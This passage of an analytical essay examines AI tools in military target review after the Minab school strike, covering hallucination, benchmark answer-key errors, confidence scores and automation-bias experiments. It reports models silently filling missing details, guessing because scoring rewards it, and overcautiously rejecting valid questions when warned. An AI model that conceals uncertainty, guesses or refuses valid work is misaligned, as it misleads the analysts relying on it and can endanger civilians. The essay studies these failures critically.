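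Real reviews probably fall between the extremes. Former intelligence officials told the Los Angeles Times that formal vetting includes reviewing any new imagery and any disagreements about what a target is. A new photograph makes a check at least partly independent, because it can contradict the record. Rereading the same folder more carefully might reveal an inconsistency, but it can't reveal an error that is consistent throughout the folder.

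### A language model that fills a gap or drops a caveat

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the question and any material it has received. Unlike a database record, a paragraph has no empty field to show where information is missing, and a fluent paragraph tends to connect facts even where the sources don't.

Suppose a search about Barracks 4 retrieves three notes: a 2014 entry listing it as a naval barracks, a 2019 remark that a wall was built on its west side for unknown reasons, and a line stating that no agency has reported on the building since. A model might summarise them as "Barracks 4 is a naval barracks, secured by a wall on its west side." The model took the building, the wall and its location from the notes but added the word "secured", which implies a military purpose for a wall that, in this example, separates school pupils from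 the navy. The summary also omits the warning that nobody has reported on the building for years.

An error like this is hard to spot because nearly every word has a source. ODNI requires analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their assumptions and judgements. The model's sentence mixes the two, and a reader would have to open the notes to separate them.

Losses of this kind can accumulate when one summary is based on another. If a caveat has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each rewriting (another invented figure), it has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five. A rewriting can also make a claim look more official, as happened with the report about the Chinese ship.

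Models can also invent details. *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*, on MiGFlug's commercial aviation blog, quotes an engineer at a Chinese aircraft design institute who warns that models make up an aircraft's length, payload, speed or combat radius, and get radar ranges wrong. This is a secondary source reporting a warning rather than a measurement, but the examples are well chosen because few readers could tell an invented combat radius of 1,100 kilometres from a real one without looking it up.

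American agencies knew of the problem when they adopted these tools. In 2024 the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, recommended treating such a model as a "crazy, drunk friend", Fortune reported. By then thousands of analysts in the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarises unclassified and commercially available material. The comparison suits analysts who want ideas from a conversation and will check them. It works less well for summaries, which people read largely to avoid opening the originals. Osiris annotates its summaries, which would at least make checking quicker if the notes lead to the right passage.

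### Three things called confidence

Suppose image software gives Barracks 4 a score of 0.93 for "barracks". The model calculates this score from the 2014 picture alone, so even a well-calibrated score applies only to the building as it was then.

An analyst's confidence level is a judgement about the basis for a conclusion. It may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI treats likelihood separately and prescribes fixed terms for it. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Analysts may not put the two in the same sentence. They could write: "This building is very likely a barracks. We have low confidence in this judgement because our newest picture is twelve years old."

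A model's score of 0.93 does not justify displaying the words "high confidence". It might justify "very likely" if the model is well calibrated, but it does not measure whether the sources are numerous, recent or independent. The official term is itself rather loose, since the standards list what confidence may rest on but do not define how much support counts as "high".

The reader's impression reflects only how sure the reader feels. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, teaching material on intelligence estimates, describes how people can grow more confident while their chances of being right stay about the same. A tidy map and a folder of four agreeing documents could easily have this effect.

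For Barracks 4, the model's score for the 2014 picture stays at 0.93 however old the picture gets. The analyst's confidence level should fall as the picture ages, but the reader's impression of confidence may well rise, because each year's review adds another signature. When officials say that confidence in the Minab site's classification stayed high, it matters a good deal whether they mean the model's score, the analyst's confidence level or the reader's impression.

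### Ten changed sites in a thousand

One possible remedy for outdated pictures is software that compares them with new ones and flags the sites that look different. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites have changed, and that the software flags 90 per cent of the changed sites and 5 per cent of the unchanged ones.

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of changes and wrongly flags about 5 per cent of unchanged sites. If 10 of 1,000 sites have changed, it will flag 9 of them, miss one, and also flag about 50 of the 990 unchanged sites. Only 9 of its roughly 59 flags, or about 15 per cent, will be right. This surprises people who expect a detector that catches 90 per cent of changes to be right in 90 per cent of its flags. The wrong flags outnumber the right ones because there are 99 unchanged sites for every changed one.

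The same detector looks much better on a list with more changed sites.

| Changed sites in 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Changed sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 50 | 15% | 1 |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 50 |

A developer who tests the software on equal numbers of changed and unchanged sites can truthfully report that 95 per cent of its flags are right. When a command then runs it on a list with few changed sites, most of its flags will be wrong, even though the software and its test score are the same.

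A tool can still be useful when only 15 per cent of its flags are correct. A reviewer who looks closely at all 59 flagged sites finds nine of the ten changes, while 59 sites picked at random would contain fewer than one on average. Checking the flagged sites at 20 minutes each takes about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole list. However, about five in six of these searches turn up nothing, which may tempt a hurried reviewer to stop looking.

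Only about one in 940 of the unflagged sites has changed, so the lack of a flag is quite reassuring for any single site. But the unflagged list still includes one changed site that nobody has a reason to open.

A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir added checks to Maven after the Minab strike, and that they have already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but judging the checks also requires knowing how many false alarms they raised and how many errors they missed. Missed errors are harder to count because someone has to examine the unflagged sites by other means.

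The result also depends on which two pictures the software compares. The software looks for differences between them, so it can miss a building that changed its function but kept its shape, and it will flag many barracks that only have new roofs. It can also miss a change made before the earlier picture was taken. The changes at Minab seem to be older than the military's own pictures of the site, so software comparing those pictures with new ones from 2026 might have found the same wall in both and flagged nothing.

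## Tests of the software

Tests make it possible to count a tool's mistakes in a way that leaks and inquiries do not, because the testers choose the questions and have an answer key, though the key may contain errors. The best-developed public tests of this kind are for text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases.

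Two widely used sets of questions, BIRD and Spider 2.0, come with databases and an answer key of human-written queries. The grader runs both the model's query and the key's query, and gives a point if they return the same rows. A query that runs without error but returns different rows earns no point.

### Thirty-one rows about the wrong country

The question is about the weather in July 2019 within five kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Slightly simplified, the answer key selects the place like this:

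```sql
ST_DWITHIN(location, ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5), 5000)
```

`ST_POINT` turns two numbers into a point on the map, and `ST_DWITHIN` keeps the rows within 5,000 metres of it. In Snowflake, the database software this set uses, `ST_POINT` takes the longitude first. The key puts the latitude first, so its point is at 51.5 degrees north and 26.75 degrees east, in north-western Ukraine. Both numbers are valid in either position, so the software raises no error. If the table covers both this point and the intended one, the query returns 31 daily rows of Ukrainian weather.

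A language model could summarise those rows in fluent English, and every number in its summary would match the database. A person made the mistake in this case, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) identifies it in the answer key.

In a search for schools, the same slip would be harder to notice. Minab lies at roughly 27 degrees north and 57 degrees east, and swapping those numbers gives a point in eastern Latvia. A search of Iranian facilities within 500 metres of that point would return an empty result, which looks the same as the result for a naval base with no school nearby. (Nobody has reported such an error at Minab.)

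Even a query that returns the right rows may be wrong. One BIRD key is meant to find the slowest lap in a motor race by sorting lap times that the database stores as text. Text sorts character by character, so a lap of 11 minutes counts as faster than one of 2 minutes. The original data did not expose the mistake, so Jin and Zhu added an invented lap of just over 11 minutes to make the faulty query fail. A query on a target database could likewise return correct results for years until somebody adds an unusual entry.

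### Errors in the answer keys

Jin and Zhu audited 498 questions from BIRD and 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model ran its own queries to flag suspicious items, and human SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 52.8 per cent of the BIRD items and 62.8 per cent of the Spider items.

Not all of these errors produce wrong rows. The count includes ambiguous questions, and seven Spider items require the query to remove quotation marks, which the question doesn't mention. One of the more serious errors involves a database of Californian schools. It has a column that distinguishes schools from school districts, but the people who prepared BIRD labelled it "unuseful" and left it out of several keys, so a search for a school can return a whole district.

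To measure the effect of the errors, Jin and Zhu took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it and reran 16 publicly available text-to-SQL programs. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 per cent and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. Twelve of the 16 programs scored higher than before, so the faulty keys had mostly made the programs look worse than they were. With only 100 questions, chance can easily shift a score by several points, so the corrected ranking is not very precise either. The programs also date from August 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

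### Questions that the data cannot answer

BIRD and Spider are built on the assumption that the database can answer every question, which is often untrue of real questions. *ABISS* (2026), a newer test, gives the example of a request to list an engineering department's administrative staff, put to a university database that has no information on them. The right response is to abstain and explain why.

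Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested how 16 models, some only weeks old, respond to flawed questions about databases. They took 1,800 questions from BIRD and the original Spider set and made a flawed version of each by changing either the question or the description of the database. One flawed question asks for "person with id 5" from a database that has no table of persons. Models tend to pick a table such as "actor" and write the query anyway.

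Each model received all 3,600 questions three times. The first time, it was told only to write a query. The second time, it was told that the question might contain errors. The table shows the results for those two rounds, in per cent.

| Model | Flaws detected, no warning | Flaws detected, with warning | Valid questions accepted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 67 | 87 |
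| GPT-6.1-Sol | 42 | 72 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27 | 71 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25 | 63 | 84 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 15 | 59 | 78 |
| Average of all 16 | 32 | 67 | 83 |

Without a warning, even the best model missed just over half the flaws. Newer models did better than their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which detected only 28 and 26 per cent respectively. Models also sometimes used their explanation to note a flaw but still wrote the query. A program that passes on only the query would lose that caveat.

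The third time, the instructions stated that every question was flawed, although half were valid. Average detection rose to 93 per cent, but models accepted only 32 per cent of the valid questions. One large model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote a query for fewer than one valid question in 200. Its detection rate of 97 per cent therefore shows mainly that it treated questions as flawed when told they were.

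Half the questions in this test are flawed, which is probably far more than in practice. If only one in 20 were flawed, about one in six of the average model's objections after a warning would be right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the share would be nearly four in five, because it rejects so few valid questions. An analyst might well prefer it to a model that detects more flaws. However, an earlier Gemini model helped screen the flawed questions for the test, which may inflate Gemini's detection rate.

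Some of the supposed false alarms may also be correct. Lin and colleagues treat the original questions as valid, but Jin and Zhu found 78 of the 498 BIRD questions they examined ambiguous. *PremiseSQL* draws partly on a filtered version of BIRD, and the filtering may have removed some of these questions. It is hard to tell how much of the apparent overcaution is a real fault without knowing how many ambiguous questions remain.

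After a warning, models detected the flaw in 97 per cent of self-contradictory questions and 86 per cent of questions that needed outside knowledge, but in only 24 per cent of ambiguous questions. An analyst's hurried "anything sensitive near this?" is ambiguous in this way. In most of the failures that Lin and colleagues classified, the model had silently filled in a missing detail.

The main gap in these tests for targeting is that they cover missing tables and columns but not missing rows. A question about schools counts as answerable if the database has a category for schools, no matter how many schools are missing from it. A model with a perfect score on *PremiseSQL* could therefore still treat an empty result as proof that there is no school.

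Other tests have similar limits. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, 2025) used 80 unanswerable questions about a cancer research database, ten in each of eight categories, so a single question changes a category's score by ten points. *LatentRefusal* (2026) makes abstention a separate step, in which software examines a model's internal signals before the model writes a query. That step also compares the question with the layout of the database, which does not show whether a school is missing from the data.

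### The reward for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and scoring both encourage models to answer questions they ought to decline. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

The first part of the argument is about how models learn from large amounts of text. A model that produced only true statements would have to tell true statements from false ones. Grammar follows patterns that a model can learn, but the function of a particular building may appear once in the training text or not at all. If the model cannot distinguish "this is a barracks" from "this is a school", some of its statements about such buildings will be false.

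The second part explains why later training does not stop models from guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers who select models by such tests end up with models that guess.

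If a test instead deducted nine points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose eight points on average (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9), and answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90 per cent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. BIRD also rewards guessing, since a program that declines to write a query scores the same as one that writes a wrong query.

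*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) largely agrees but notes that WildBench, a test that grades real user chats on a ten-point scale, does give partial credit for uncertainty. Its guidelines still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor hallucinations. Developers also train models on ratings from people, who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a new scoring rule for benchmarks would leave part of the incentive in place.

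*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two explanations that complement this one. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. If the proof is right, developers can reduce and disclose errors but never eliminate them, though it doesn't establish how often a model errs on questions about buildings. The second is that human raters favour answers that agree with them. This matters more for target review, because an analyst who asks "this is the barracks, right?" may get a yes only because that answer agrees with the analyst.

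The results of *PremiseSQL* only partly fit the argument about guessing. A one-line warning doubled the detection rate, so the models could recognise many flaws that they had ignored. But several models also began rejecting valid questions, which suggests that they often cannot tell valid questions from flawed ones. If scoring were the only problem, the warning should have made them reject only the flawed questions. Better scoring would make a model more willing to admit ignorance, but the model would still need to recognise when it does not know the answer.

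### Stated confidence

A calibration test groups answers by the model's stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right. The evidence on language models is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, by contrast, describes models as systematically overestimating how likely they are to be right. Both may be correct, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options. An analyst who types "what is this building?" supplies no options, and the right answer may not be among the possibilities the model evaluates.

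*PremiseSQL* includes a crude measure of this kind, because in two of its rounds the model had to label each question valid or invalid. Half the questions in the sample were flawed. After a warning that the question might contain errors, about 73 per cent of the "valid" labels were correct. Models wrote a query for more than 99.9 per cent of the questions they had labelled valid, so the presence of a query adds almost no information beyond the label.

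Good calibration alone is also not enough to make scores useful. Software that is right about 60 per cent of objects and gives every object a score of 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help a reviewer find the errors. To be useful, scores have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Users need rules for acting on a tool's confidence scores. Without them, one reviewer may treat a score of 0.7 as a reason to look again while another treats it as a pass. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that American intelligence has little doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven in 2023.

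### When documents disagree

Tests with conflicting documents typically give a model two contradictory passages and check whether it picks the right one or reports the disagreement. Models can be good at spotting an explicit contradiction. In *PremiseSQL*, after a warning, they detected 92 per cent of the cases in which a question contradicted the layout of the database.

Deciding which side to believe is harder, and a test can reward the wrong choice. BIRD supplies notes with some questions. One note wrongly equates "grades 1 through 12" with "K-12", the American term for schooling from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. A model that followed the note would match the answer key, while one that correctly excluded kindergarten could lose the point. A high score on such an item shows that the model follows the supplied document even when the document is wrong, which is the wrong behavior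 for software that reads old target folders.

The "unuseful" label in the Californian database is closer to a stale record, because the column's description was wrong but its data was correct. Jin and Zhu found the error by looking at the data. A program can do the same if it has access to the data and a reason to check it, but it cannot detect the error from the description alone.

Dates make the problem harder. A tester who writes two conflicting passages can decide that the newer one is correct. In the invented case of Barracks 4, however, the 2025 summary only repeats the 2014 entry, while the 2019 remark is based on observation of the building. A model that always uses the newest document would do well on such a test but get Barracks 4 wrong.

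### Maven's eyesight

For satellite and drone pictures, the figures closest to military use are for Maven's object recognition, though most are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* covers the first combat trials in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy*, both reviews of Manson's book on Maven, add figures from other places. According to Livingstone in Military Times, the comparison with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

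| Date | Conditions | Maven | Human analysts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Drone video, Middle East, a week into trials | About 80% | – | Trajectory Magazine |
| From late 2017 | Drone video, Somalia | Under 50% | – | Kraus |
| Before 2026 | Afghanistan | 70% | – | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Before 2026 | Philippines, with models that reached 70% in Afghanistan | 30% | – | *Point, click, destroy* |
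| Published 2024 | Overall | About 60% | 84% | Military Times |
| Published 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Under 30% | – | Military Times |

Overall, Maven got about 40 of every 100 objects wrong, compared with 16 for the analysts, who worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's bad-weather figure has no equivalent here for human analysts, who also see less through snow and cloud.

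The rows are hard to compare because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose 100 trucks are in view, the software marks 80 objects as trucks, and 60 of those marks are right. It has found 60 per cent of the trucks, and 75 per cent of its marks are correct. A newspaper could report either number as the software's accuracy. The figure for Somalia is based on the software's marks, more than half of which were wrong, even though the developers had trained the first models on Somali footage.

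The models did worse in the Philippines because they had learned to find people against dusty yellow ground, and there the people walked in front of green jungle. In Ukraine, the software struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Airwars also lists dense foliage and decoys as problems. A single score for all conditions is therefore little help to a commander about to use the software somewhere new.

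A detector that is worse than people overall can still help them by catching things they miss. During one early raid, Maven's software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, according to Kraus. How much the software and the analysts add to each other depends on how often they miss the same things, which the average scores don't show.

There seems to be no newer public accuracy figure. In 2023 Mark Munsell, the NGA official whose directorate oversaw Maven, said that Maven's actual detection performance was classified and "not good enough" (Via Satellite, *Despite Advances in AI Technology, it's Still Not 'Good Enough'*, 2023). He said commanders expected every object to be correctly identified and located to within two metres. Two years later the agency's director announced that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by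 80 per cent (quoted in Defense One, 2025). He partly credited better models, but the figure measures speed rather than accuracy. MeriTalk reports that NGA has also begun to accredit models for accuracy and reliability, but no scores from that programme appear to be public.

Pierson now calls computer vision mature and blames institutions for adopting it too slowly. This need not contradict Munsell. The models have had three more years to improve, and her main examples are spotting change over wide areas and tracking ships and vehicles, which are easier than identifying a target. She notes that an analyst may only need to know that something is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to know which model of tank. Her information is current to 7 January 2026, before the strike on Minab.

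None of these percentages applies to recognising a school. Public question sets about satellite pictures also tend to focus on what is visible, such as the number of ships in a harbour, rather than on what a building is for.

The claims about Minab itself are weaker still. Albergotti's sources gave only their opinion that AI would have been unlikely to miss the changes in the pictures. On the blog AI Realist, msukhareva describes an experiment in which Claude picked out the school as a primary target from satellite imagery, but this was an informal trial on one building, chosen after the strike. A proper test would mix a few hundred former military buildings with others still in military use, hide the outcome from the testers, and give people and software the same dated pictures.

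### A record that nothing contradicts

No public test uses classified target data, so outsiders cannot say how well these scores predict performance on that data. Pierson writes that classification rules routinely keep even developers from the images they need to retrain their models. Agencies may have run better tests in secret.

The public questions are probably easier than real ones. BIRD's questions come with explanatory notes, though some of the notes are wrong, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws they constructed may not resemble the mistakes people make. An analyst's question may contain several of these flaws and a misspelt place name, and the database may store many of its facts as free text.

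Better models should gradually reduce many of the errors in these tests, but they cannot correct an outdated record if no information available to them contradicts it. Suppose 1,000 folders each contain only an old barracks entry and an old picture, and ten of the buildings have since become schools. If those ten folders look just like the other 990, no model could tell the schools from the barracks. The best it could do is give every building a 99 per cent chance of being a barracks. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer who approved every building with a score of 99 per cent would approve all ten schools.

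A better model would help if the target folder contained a clue that a weaker model missed, or if the better model could search outside the folder. At Minab, there were clues in the painted walls and on the school's website. It is not publicly known whether any software that handled the target could access them.

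## Experiments on people who use automated advice

Experimenters measure how often people act on a tool's wrong answers by building an aid that fails at planned moments. They then compare its users with people who do the same task without it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the classic experiment. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

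### A helper that sometimes fails

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

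Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the map and gauges were always right. The table shows the average results.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
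| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 noticed | 5.8 noticed |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 resisted | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what the totals leave over. Students without the aid received no directives, so they had none to resist.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six unannounced events (2.4 on average), against 3 per cent for students without it. The difference was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong directives, although checking the map or gauges would have shown that each one was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

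Students with the aid did better over all 100 events than those without it. The unaided students did better only on the 12 events where the aid failed, but the published abstract states that they outperformed the aided students. Aviation Today (2000) said the results should alarm designers of modern cockpits.

Each correct prompt from the aid raised the chance of a right response by about 13 percentage points, and each failure lowered it by about 52, so one failure cancelled the benefit of about four correct prompts. The aid was right for 88 per cent of events. If these effects were the same at lower accuracy, it would have stopped being useful at about 80 per cent. People would presumably have been more suspicious of a less accurate aid, though, so the real threshold may be lower.

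On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Those who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of omission and commission, though the correlations were moderate (−0.35 and −0.44 respectively). Skitka reports the opposite conclusion, apparently by treating the estimated failure rate as a measure of reliability. A low opinion of a tool seems to help somewhat, but people can underrate it and still follow it when it is wrong.

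In a second experiment, with 144 students, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events on average and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives.

### Where the attention goes

Skitka considered two explanations for why people follow a wrong directive from an automated aid. They may never check the gauge that contradicts it, or they may read the gauge and believe the aid anyway.

Researchers had usually studied complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine, separately from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews both and gives attention a central role. The review found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

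The flight simulator shows how this could happen. A student who neglects the joystick sees the aircraft drift off target, but when she neglects a gauge, usually nothing goes wrong, because the aid announces the event anyway. Each uneventful minute makes it seem safer to check the gauges less often, so she is probably looking elsewhere when the aid misses an event. For the same reason, she has no recent gauge reading when the aid gives a wrong directive.

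If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than the unaided students, but the two groups' steering did not differ significantly. The aided students did not find the work easier either. Perhaps they saved too little attention to affect their steering, or they paid less attention overall.

Parasuraman and Riley, who call overreliance "misuse" of automation, list workload and the machine's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. Consistency poses a problem for developers. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

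Better software can therefore make its users worse at catching the errors that remain, though the total number of missed errors may still fall. Suppose a tool mislabels 100 of 1,000 buildings and reviewers catch half of those errors, so 50 get through. A better version mislabels only 20, but the reviewers are now used to it being right and catch just two, so 18 get through. The overall result has improved, but the review has become almost worthless, and a commander who counts on it as a separate safeguard is mistaken.

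### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a much larger sample, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. Most then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst, and it was randomly correct or incorrect. Each participant completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds.

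Horowitz and Kahn's main result concerns participants' knowledge of AI. They measured it with two quiz questions and with questions about how much participants had heard about AI and what experience they had with programming and AI applications. The table gives the predicted chance that a participant changed an answer after advice from the AI.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
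| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot come closest to relying on it appropriately.

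The high end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a combined index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The rise from 20 to 25 per cent is also small. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the AI was right about half the time. The curve shows who is easily swayed, which is related to overreliance but not the same thing.

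Most participants were also bad at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback, they identified 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. It is hard to call people overreliant for taking advice when they do little better than chance.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or younger with some university education. The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

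When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in about 8 per cent of trials and the public in about 18 per cent. These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The uncertainty ranges are 4 to 12 per cent for the cadets and 15 to 21 for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. (Kahn and colleagues also give unadjusted rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these divide by a total that includes trials in which the AI was right.)

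Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets' attitudes fit this explanation. They were more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers, and they tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree. But in the statistical model, a participant's AI background did not predict the errors.

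A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, and so had less need of advice. They got 77 per cent right in practice, compared with 52 per cent for matched members of the public. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and just under half of the invited cadets took part.

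This evidence is still more relevant to targeting than most, because the participants will become officers. Earlier studies by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow also involved American cadets and other military personnel, but Kahn and colleagues describe them as studies of trust in AI and its appropriate use rather than errors on a task.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject automated advice that they ought to take. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It can also lead to deaths, if a planner dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school.

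Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and members of the public did so in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

The number of trials makes this conclusion doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44 per cent of rounds, which gives about 519 trials with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them. But there were only two possible answers, so the AI must often have agreed with the participant. A cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept her answer may have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

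If so, the aversion figures are too high. The 8 and 18 per cent rates of following bad advice would be too low, because they would include trials in which the AI repeated the participant's own mistake, leaving no other answer to switch to. Neither problem removes the gap between cadets and the public, but the comparison between aversion and automation bias needs recalculating.

Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice probably matters too. In both aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Earlier laboratory work found that people tend to neglect an aid in this situation, and most of the college students in a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues did so. A target reviewer usually sees the advice first. The building is already labeled a barracks when she opens the folder, so she has no answer of her own to defend and may accept a wrong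 label more readily than the cadets did.

Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, but the evidence does not show whether the crew distrusted the ship's system or misread it. Similarly, an experiment that records only final answers can't show whether a participant who ignored good advice distrusted it or misread it. She may also just have been sure of her own answer, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

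### Telling justified reliance from overreliance

Following a tool is reasonable when the tool is more likely to be right than the person using it, given what that person knows and has time to check. To detect overreliance, a study therefore has to measure how accurate people are alone, how accurate the tool is alone, and how people respond when the tool is right and when it is wrong. It also has to establish whether people could have noticed the tool's errors.

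Suppose a reviewer working alone classifies 800 of 1,000 buildings correctly, and a tool classifies 900 correctly. If she always accepts the tool's answer, her errors fall from 200 to 100. A study that looked only at those 100 buildings would find that she followed wrong advice every time, which sounds like blind trust, but it would miss the overall drop in errors.

Suppose that for 40 of the tool's 100 errors, the folder contains a recent photograph that contradicts the label. The reviewer could have caught these with reasonable effort, so accepting them was overreliance. For the other 60, nothing in the folder suggests an error. Approving them is just as bad for the people inside the buildings, but more scepticism about the tool would not have helped her tell those 60 from the 900 it got right.

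By this standard, the clearest evidence of overreliance in Skitka's experiment is that students followed wrong directives. They knew that the gauges were always right, and they could have caught the aid's mistakes by checking the gauges on the same screen. Their only excuse for not looking was that they were also steering with a joystick. The missed events are slightly weaker evidence, because it makes sense to watch a gauge less often if an aid usually monitors it. But the students' steering did not measurably improve as a result.

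The aircraft experiments are harder to judge. A participant who had just scored 52 per cent in practice, and was then told that an AI had "undergone extensive testing and training", had good reason to trust the AI over herself. She could not have known that the experimenters had made half its recommendations wrong. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so she could not always check the advice. The easier rounds avoid this last problem, which is presumably why Kahn and colleagues used them.

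One result from Horowitz and Kahn comes closer to measuring whether people know when to follow advice, which matters more than how often they follow it. Among participants with low practice scores, they compared changes from wrong to right answers on good advice with changes from right to wrong answers on bad advice. The good changes made up about 50 per cent of the total for people with little AI background, no better than chance, and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. If this holds up, knowing about AI helps people choose when to follow its advice.

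Plain accuracy also counts every error equally. In the aircraft experiments, it would count shooting at a friend the same as sparing an enemy. Suppose a second reviewer rejects 60 of the tool's 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of its 900 right ones. She makes 130 errors, 30 more than the reviewer who accepts everything. But if the 100 wrong answers are schools labelled as barracks, she has saved 60 schools, while leaving 90 real barracks alone or sending them back for another look. Most people would prefer her to review the list.

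### Confidence labels, time, explanations and experience

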